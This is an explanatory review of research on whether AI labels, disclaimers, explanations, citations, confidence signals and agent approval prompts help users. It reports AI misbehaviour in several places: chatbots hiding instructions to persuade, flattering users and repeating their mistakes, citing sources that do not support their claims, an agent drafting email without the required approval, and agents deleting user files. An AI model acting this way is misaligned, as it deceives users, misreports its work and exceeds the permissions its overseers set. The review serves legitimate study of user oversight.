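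One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the European Union's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that the conversation partner was a chatbot. They had to stay on this page for at least ten seconds, and banners repeated the message throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card with added text stating that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and would conceal this goal. The added text also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions. The server that ran the chatbot received no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

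Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by 6.3 points when the card also disclosed the chatbot's intent and instructions. In the preregistered analysis, the AI label made a difference of 0.06 points (90% confidence interval about −2 to +2). The interval excludes any effect as large as 3.7 points, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Disclosing the intent and instructions as well reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

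The AI label was easy to notice and understand, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But almost everyone would have known without it, since 98% to 99% of every group, including the group without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

Participants had not fully recognized the chatbot's intent on their own. Those who learned of it were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, looked harder for flaws in the arguments, and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these reactions after opinions had changed, so they can't establish that the extra scrutiny caused the smaller shift in opinion.

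They note several limits. The third group's card combined the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to conceal the goal, so nobody knows which part mattered. Each person saw the card once, and its effect could fade if people saw one every day. The study used policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Participants had to complete two rounds, whereas many people would close a real campaign's chat as soon as they read such a notice.

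The disclosure also depends on honest reporting. The researchers could quote the chatbot's instructions accurately because they had supplied them, using instructions from an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues. A dishonest campaign could disclose a harmless purpose and give its chatbot a different one. The researchers therefore argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

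A disclosure that makes a chatbot less persuasive doesn't necessarily reduce harm. For example, a public health agency might use a chatbot to persuade people with accurate information, and a disclosure could make them resist good advice. In the experiment, the intent disclosure also led people to judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and to support stronger penalties against it. The disclosure gave people more control over their opinions, but the study did not measure whether those opinions became more accurate.

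The wording may help explain why this disclosure worked and the flattery warnings did not. The flattery banners warned that the chatbot "may" agree with users, although its instructions all but required it to. A card stating "This chatbot has instructions to take your side, whatever you did", with those instructions below, would have been closer to the intent disclosure, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test one. Companies could rarely use such a card, because flattery in ordinary chatbots comes largely from training and there may be no written instruction to quote. Another possible reason for the different results is that people find it easier to discount an argument about tax than reassurance about their own conduct.

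### Disclaimers about mistakes

Good evidence is scarcer on warnings that an answer may be wrong. Todkar, a high-school student in California, ran a small exploratory study of disclaimers on short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Each text had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Half of the texts contained persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". Across the 24 versions, 52 people produced 378 usable sets of ratings.

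Participants rated their trust in the texts at 3.94 out of 5 on average. They rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 when it was bold, 3.26 when it was a top banner, and 3.23 when it was small. The differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant.

However, people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, which suggests that the question did not measure influence well. Todkar also describes a "transparency paradox", in which a warning makes an AI seem honest and therefore more trustworthy. The evidence for this is written comments, such as one from a participant whose confidence rose because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. The study reports no comparison of trust with and without a disclaimer, so the paradox remains a plausible hypothesis. Participants also did not have to make a real decision or check a claim.

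Medical disclaimers have become much rarer in AI models' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and early 2025 the same 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly stated a limitation, such as not being qualified to give medical advice. Disclaimers fell from 26.3% of answers for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024, and 0.97% for those from 2025.

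The 2022 rate is unreliable because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the newest models had very low rates: 0% for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in only 5.2% of answers about test results and 2.5% of answers about the safety of medicines, two areas where a mistake can be dangerous. The woman's question about potassium and her tablets involves both.

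The paper also reports that disclaimers on answers about medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the 1.05% figure conflicts with the paper's more detailed results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, added disclaimers to at least 26% of its answers for every type of image. That alone would put a simple average of the four models above 6%.

Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer in that study, and models often give such advice. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis and colleagues gave 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. All four models gave more urgent advice when the symptoms were more serious.

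Grok 3's results show how much the definition matters. In the first study, none of its answers to medical questions contained a disclaimer. In the second, 89% contained explicit or urgent advice to see a professional. The questions also differed. Reis and colleagues selected people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen a doctor about them, so a referral was an obvious response. They excluded questions that depended on an attached laboratory report. They used GPT-4o to classify the answers, including GPT-4o's own, and its agreement with two doctors was only moderate to substantial.

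A referral gives the reader a next step, which a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" does not. But three of the models usually recommended a professional even for symptoms that the researchers considered suitable for self-care or a later check. Readers who get this advice after every question may stop thinking it applies to the specific question they asked. Neither study measured whether anyone followed the advice.

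Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the studies do not give a rate for the chatbots people use in late 2026. Their counts also leave out any permanent notice in a company's app, such as a line under the text box, because both teams reached the models through programming interfaces.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York requires companion chatbots, which offer friendship or emotional support, to give users a reminder at least once every three hours that no human is replying. California has a similar law, SB 243, that focuses on minors. Supporters of these laws expect people to depend less on a companion if they remember that it cannot feel anything for them.

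Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper from February 2026, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They point to several studies in which people with strong attachments to chatbots already knew their companions were not human. Such people may confide in a chatbot because it is a machine and will not judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. Reminders meant to weaken that attachment could therefore strengthen it.

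Their second concern is distress. Some users feel supported by a companion but sad that it is artificial. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026) in an interview for *Ask the expert* that reminders may worsen this sadness in people who feel they have nobody else to rely on. She and Laestadius fear that, in extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They want researchers to find out which wording and timing protect people.

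Laestadius and Campos-Castillo base this argument on research on attachment and loneliness. They did not run an experiment comparing users who received reminders with users who didn't, so the size of either risk is unknown. People may confide in a chatbot because they know it is a machine, but it does not follow that reminding them makes them confide more. The concern about distress holds even if reminders tell users nothing new, since a familiar fact can hurt when it interrupts a conversation about being alone.

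The persuasion experiment offers limited reassurance. Its AI label had no meaningful effect on how warmly participants felt towards the chatbot, but they were discussing public policy with an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes, not relying on it for company.

The disagreement matters most for when reminders appear. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, agree that merely telling users a companion is artificial does too little. They favour fuller disclosures, such as one proposed in North Carolina that a companion is a statistical model with no emotions. They also suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about reminders in those conversations and expect them to be less harmful in calmer ones. A trial could compare the two approaches,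 provided it included isolated users and could stop quickly if they became distressed.

### The right to know

An AI disclosure can be justified even if it changes nobody's behaviour. When a patient's AI agent calls a clinic, the receptionist has an interest in knowing that the caller is a machine, whether or not she then books the appointment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat this as a right to be informed, linked to personal autonomy and human dignity as well as to the prevention of fraud and deception. On this view, a label can still be worth having when an experiment finds that it does not change how persuasive a message is, though a company should not then present the label as protection against persuasion.

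Labels may also be more informative outside a chat. A person who opens a chatbot usually knows it is an AI, but someone scrolling a social media feed may not know whether a photograph or post came from one. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr state that their results do not cover feeds.

Even there, the benefit depends on the content. If a realistic video appears to show a politician taking a bribe, learning that an AI made it removes the main reason to believe it. If a written argument relies on real statistics, its origin matters less. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written persuasive messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Fact-checkers' labels have reduced both belief in false content and sharing of it, but they mark a particular claim as false, which an "AI-generated" label does not.

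### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has required several of these disclosures since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply. The law distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them professionally.

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
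| Providers | Add machine-readable marks to AI-made text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Deployers | Inform people exposed to AI that infers emotions or sorts them by biometric data | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers | Label deepfakes, and some AI-made text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

The extra four months applied only to the marks. From 2 August, a chatbot already on sale in July still had to disclose that it was AI. Deepfakes made and text published before that date need no label.

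The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission reads the law. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually suffice. The system must also say that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused. An agent that makes bookings should identify itself as an AI and name the person it is acting for.

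Providers can omit the notice when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. Frei and Sparzynski had warned that this exception might exempt well-known chatbots and many AI companions. The European Commission has since interpreted it narrowly. Coding assistants available only to professional developers can rely on it, but products open to the general public cannot, because the public includes children and people with little experience of AI.

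The duties on content leave larger gaps. Software can detect a machine-readable mark, but a person looking at the marked image may see nothing unusual. Deployers are responsible for visible labels, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the law doesn't cover someone who shares a deepfake in a purely personal capacity. Text also needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Readers therefore can't assume that an unlabelled post was made without AI.

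Most companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

Article 50 makes only one of the four messages compulsory, "this is AI". It does not require a chatbot to warn that it flatters people or to disclose that it has instructions to change their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising. Those rules require an advertisement to name its sponsor and, if it uses personal data to target people, to explain how it selected them. An equivalent rule for chatbots would add the chatbot's purpose to the AI label.

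In the guidelines, the Commission also acknowledges that people can stop noticing repeated banners, but it considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary for AI companions and for conversations in which users may be in emotional distress. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, a badly timed reminder could hurt those same users.

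## Do explanations, sources and confidence signals help users catch errors?

Explanations, source links and confidence signals apply to a particular answer, unlike a general disclaimer, so they could help users decide whether to doubt it. In recent experiments, written explanations mostly led people to accept more answers, including wrong ones. Source links helped somewhat, but most people never opened them. Signals of doubt changed people's confidence more than their decisions.

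### Measuring overreliance

Researchers can measure overreliance on an AI as the share of its wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that people reject. Researchers need both figures, because someone who rejects every answer never overrelies but also gets no help from the AI.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about medicines and gets 80 right. A user judges correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

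| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60 (75%) | 10 (50%) | 70 |
| Persuasive aid | 72 (90%) | 13 (65%) | 79 |
| Informative aid | 68 (85%) | 6 (30%) | 82 |
| Accepting everything unread | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 80 |

The persuasive aid raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same 15 percentage points, so users are no better at telling them apart, and overreliance grows from 50% to 65%. Correct judgements still rise from 70 to 79, but only because most of the answers were right to begin with. If the chatbot had been right on 50 of the 100 questions, the same shift would have left correct judgements unchanged at 62.5.

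For this reason, many experiments use an AI that is wrong half the time. This helps reveal which aids persuade users without helping them catch errors, but it also makes accepting an answer riskier than it is with a more accurate chatbot.

People who rely too much on AI can do worse than they would without it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People who could consult the model answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% for people who couldn't. Paying participants for correct answers raised the accuracy of those with the model to only 16%.

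### Six kinds of help

The table applies each aid to the woman who asked whether her blood-pressure tablets could explain her high potassium.

| Aid | Example | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | "Some of these tablets make the kidneys retain potassium" | She can look for gaps or contradictions |
| Linked source | A link to the tablets' official leaflet | She can compare the answer with the original |
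| Verbal doubt | "I'm not sure, but..." | She can hold off and ask a pharmacist |
| Numerical confidence | "70% confident" | She can decide how much checking is worthwhile |
| Highlighting | Colour behind a doubtful dose | She knows which detail to check |
| Cognitive forcing | The chatbot asks for her own view before it answers | She has a judgement of her own to compare with the AI's |

Early research on these aids mostly used AI systems that made a single prediction or recommendation. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that design features that prompt people to think analytically, known as cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

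Across five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided (summarised in *AI Watchdog*, 2026). A sum is quick to check if the chatbot shows every line. The claim that certain tablets raise potassium is much harder to check, because a reader who doubts the answer will find the reason given for it no easier to test.

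### Written reasons

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered every question, and participants did not know that half its answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

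| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Without any aid, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both. Links alone helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

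Whether links work better with or without an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, people's final answers were correct 53% of the time with links alone and 52% with links and an explanation. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a chatbot that was right 80% of the time, their final answers would be correct 65% of the time with links alone and 69% with links and an explanation. A company with an accurate chatbot could therefore improve its users' average results by adding explanations, while making the remaining errors harder to catch.

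Some explanations contradicted the wrong answers they accompanied. For the question about Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had such contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

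Many newer models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and companies often show users a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people judge answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. High-school graduates, 25 for each version of the experiment, saw eight problems in the style of India's hardest engineering entrance exam. The AI answered four correctly. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

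| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their figures the full trace improved it just as much. The two-sided explanation did produce the lowest overreliance, with people accepting about 7 fewer wrong answers per 100 than when they were shown no explanation. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

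Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more than any other version, even though those arguments led them to accept the most wrong answers. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings might therefore pick the worst version for catching errors.

### How often people open links

Source links can help users catch errors only if they open them. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. For every 100 wrong answers that came with links, participants opened a link for 25 and rejected about 9 of those 25. People who opened a link rejected wrong answers 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though the people who opened links may have been more careful anyway. The links were also unusually good, since all were real and relevant and most led to accurate information.

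People seem to check less in everyday use. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and only about 1% of visits to those pages led to a click on a source cited in the summary. The researchers counted up to three sources per summary, so they could have missed a few clicks. Many searches also have answers that hardly need checking, such as a shop's opening hours.

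Surveys give higher figures. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a UK survey said they click through to links. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey as part of a study for a publishers' association. The two figures measure different things, since a person who sometimes clicks may still ignore nearly every link.

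Chatbot answers may often lack a link for users to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined about 369,000 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer, drawn from two collections of real chatbot conversations. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, and 1.3% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time, which suggests a true figure closer to 21%. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw on screen.

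In 29% of these exchanges, the user asked for evidence or disputed the answer. How often users did this varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, they questioned at least 70% of the answers they replied to. The records do not show whether anyone clicked a link or checked elsewhere, so the 29% figure does not measure how many answers people verified.

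### How often sources support the answer

Opening a link can also mislead if the page is on the right subject but does not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions that required them to search the web and write a report with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

- 94% to 100% of links worked.
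- 81% to 96% led to a relevant page.
- 39% to 77% led to a page that supported the specific claim.

A user who opens a link, sees a page about potassium and closes it has checked only that the page is relevant. The page may not support a specific detail in the AI's answer, such as a number or a dose, and the user would have to read further down to find out.

More searching made the problem worse. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 use its search tools up to 150 times instead of twice, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links stayed relevant, so a longer report that seemed more thorough could be less reliable without readers noticing.

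The test was strict. An AI judge counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was uncertain, and the separate program that matched links to claims applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. The team reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which the share of claims supported by their sources ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research tool to 94% for Claude with search. But it also reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses that AI systems cited were fabricated. The share of supported claims depends on the model, the task and the definition of support.

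How often a chatbot cites sources is not a reliable cue to its accuracy either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on news questions. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 85% of its answers, and was right 94% of the time, while GPT-5 cited them in 98% and was right 85% of the time.

Citations may work better when they make checking easy, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' results would predict. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about customers' behaviour on a website, such as how many put an item in their basket. Users can click on a claim to see the analysis behind it. When the chatbot sometimes made mistakes, participants tended to rate wrong claims as less accurate if they came with these citations than if they came with computer code or no support. For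 the woman with high potassium, the equivalent would be showing the relevant sentence from the leaflet beside the answer, instead of a link to the whole document.

### Expressions of doubt

A model's internal probabilities may contain useful information about its reliability that its answer doesn't convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, judged 40 exam or trivia questions.

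For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models were more confident in the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models begin with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. When the team selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations.

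However, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. When they overrode the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell the reader the right one, so an expression of doubt is most useful to someone who can check with a pharmacist or a good reference, which participants could not do. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but the problem comes as much from the reader's limited knowledge as from the model.

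The exact wording matters too. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. In real conversations, any effect seems slight. Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of users asking for evidence to users proceeding was about 10% higher when an answer expressed uncertainty. This is a correlation, so the uncertain answers may just have concerned harder questions.

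### Confidence scores and highlighting

A numerical confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Scores are therefore most likely to give users false reassurance on hard questions, where they most need a warning.

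In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty in an AI model's answers with showing none. They gave 192 US graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, four of which the model answered wrongly. Participants could open the model's links or search the web before deciding.

One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw coloured highlights on the words the model had generated with the least confidence. None of the displays significantly changed how often participants reached the right answer, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups.

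The highlights had the same effect as the persuasive aid in the worked example. People who saw them accepted 89% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% for people who saw no signal. One possible reason is that the highlights reflect how predictable each word was, not whether the claim is true. A model can split probability between "raises" and "increases" when both would state the same fact, and it can assign high probability to a wrong dose. A reader may then assume an unmarked dose is safe.

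The diagram made people less confident in their own answers and less likely to open links or search the web. The paper reports that 32% of people used links with the diagram, compared with 56% without a signal. But the size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper also lists link use in the diagram group as 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, both below the overall 32%. If the drop is real, people can end up relying on a detailed display of uncertainty instead of checking the answer.

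Other evidence on highlighting is more favourable. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises a controlled comparison in which word-level uncertainty signals and removing the AI's direct answer each reduced overreliance. Both often slowed users down, and neither reliably improved appropriate reliance (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones).

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is meant to stop people from accepting an AI's answer automatically. A product can make users wait for the answer, hide it until they ask, or have them commit to their own answer first. Someone who has already written "200 mg" is more likely to notice when the AI recommends 2,000 mg.

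Results on cognitive forcing since 2021 have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with advice from an AI. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing may have made people defer to an AI more.

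The method also depends on users having a basis for a first judgement. A pharmacist can estimate a dose before seeing the AI's, but the woman with high potassium may not know whether her tablets are the cause. Asking her to guess first would slow her down and give her little to compare the AI's answer with.

### Short lessons for users

Teaching people how chatbots fail could in principle protect them in every product they use. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a brief lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

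Students who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. They also rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19%, and this difference was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made them warier of ChatGPT in general without helping them spot its mistakes. The study had few students, so it could have missed a useful reduction in overreliance.

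Longer training may do better. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* describes a study of 116 middle-school students, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work, why they fail and how to question them. On later science tasks, those who had attended asked follow-up questions more often (59% compared with 28%) and judged the AI's answers more accurately, though AI for Education calls the gains modest.

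In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied people who worked through a ranking task with a chatbot. When users included their own mistaken rankings in the conversation, the chatbot's advice tended to repeat the mistakes, and the users' final results were worse. Training users in AI literacy and prompting made the chatbot copy wrong rankings less often but did not stop errors from spreading. Adding an explanation or confidence score to such advice could make users more confident in their own mistakes.

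## Do approval prompts keep users in control of AI agents?

A user can reconsider a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an AI agent may have already sent an email by the time the user notices a mistake. An approval prompt lets the user stop the agent first, though it offers little protection if the user clicks "allow" out of habit. In an experiment with 1,053 people, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command. People did better in smaller studies with fewer prompts, but they still allowed many unwanted actions.

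### Six ways to control an agent

Suppose the woman with high potassium asks an agent to book her doctor's appointment and tidy the folder that holds her medical records. The agent could send her results to the wrong clinic or delete her only copy of them. Designers have six main ways to prevent such mistakes, and each requires her to know something different.

| Design | What happens | What the user must know |
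|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent pauses before every action that needs permission | What this action will do, including effects the prompt leaves out |
| Approval of a plan | The agent describes its steps before it starts | Whether the plan fits her goal, and whether the agent will keep to it |
| Standing rules | The product allows, blocks or asks about a type of action according to rules she set earlier | Which future actions each rule will cover |
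| Sandbox | The agent works in an isolated space with access to only some files and websites | What the space contains, and what the agent could damage there |
| Automated review | A second AI model allows or blocks each action | What the reviewer checks, and what it tends to miss |
| Stop and undo | She interrupts the agent or reverses its work | That something has gone wrong, while she can still fix it |

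Most products combine several of these controls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 agents in use in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval during a task, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 let users write rules. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, separates the sandbox, which determines what the agent can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask for approval.

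*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the control to the possible damage. An agent could browse websites without asking while the product keeps a record, but it should generally show a preview or ask for confirmation before it transfers money or deletes files.

Any of these designs can fail the operation test. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found several gaps:

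- With its email permission on "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created a draft without asking. An automated reviewer had apparently inferred permission from the user's request.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, offered no way to take back access to a folder. Old sessions kept their access if the user reopened them.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote web browser, had no permission settings at all, and it could open Gmail without asking.

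Companies change these products often, so some of the gaps may have closed since.

### Why people choose "always allow"

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many approval prompts. It develops easily because almost every request is harmless, so a person who has clicked "allow" 200 times without a problem has learned that reading the prompt makes no difference.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true rates of carelessness may be higher.

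The interviews help explain the habit. One developer said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. Another stopped caring once the requests looked familiar, and a third approved requests without much thought when rushing to meet a deadline. But people also adjust their scrutiny to the risk. In the survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and some interviewees relaxed only when the agent was working in a sandbox.

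A person can stay busy with an agent without checking its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed a mistake when an automatic test failed. When the tests passed despite a mistake, they often missed it and remained confident. Many had run their own checks, but these were too general to expose the mistake.

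The easiest way for users to avoid approval prompts is to turn them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for the company's coding agent. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some system commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for such commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

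"Always allow" can also cover far more than the user intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reply to a product inquiry. The agent requests permission to search the sales folder for prices, and the user clicks "always allow". Many products apply that permission to the whole search tool, so the agent can later search the user's entire home directory without asking. If the user has also allowed all emails, the agent can send what it finds to a stranger.

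Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval. In one case, a user turned off delete protection to let the agent remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Another 31 reports involved prompts that did not reveal what the user was approving. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. Since people mostly post about things that went wrong, the reports cannot show how often agents cause damage. They also cannot show how many of the 80 cases a prompt would have prevented.

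### People and a classifier judge the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code. It reported at the time that users had been approving 97% of prompts for individual actions but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented.

An attentive user would also approve nearly every request if nearly every request were safe, so the 97% figure does not prove carelessness. OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it examines. Likewise, a user who rejects a plan may prefer another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with a question about what they want than with a request to run one command.

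Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, the text of an approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Anthropic's classifier then judged the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked 6, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

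| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either human reviewers or the classifier could veto a command, together they would have blocked 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is 800 more than human review alone, but only 6 more than the classifier alone. People would have had to answer every prompt to catch those 6.

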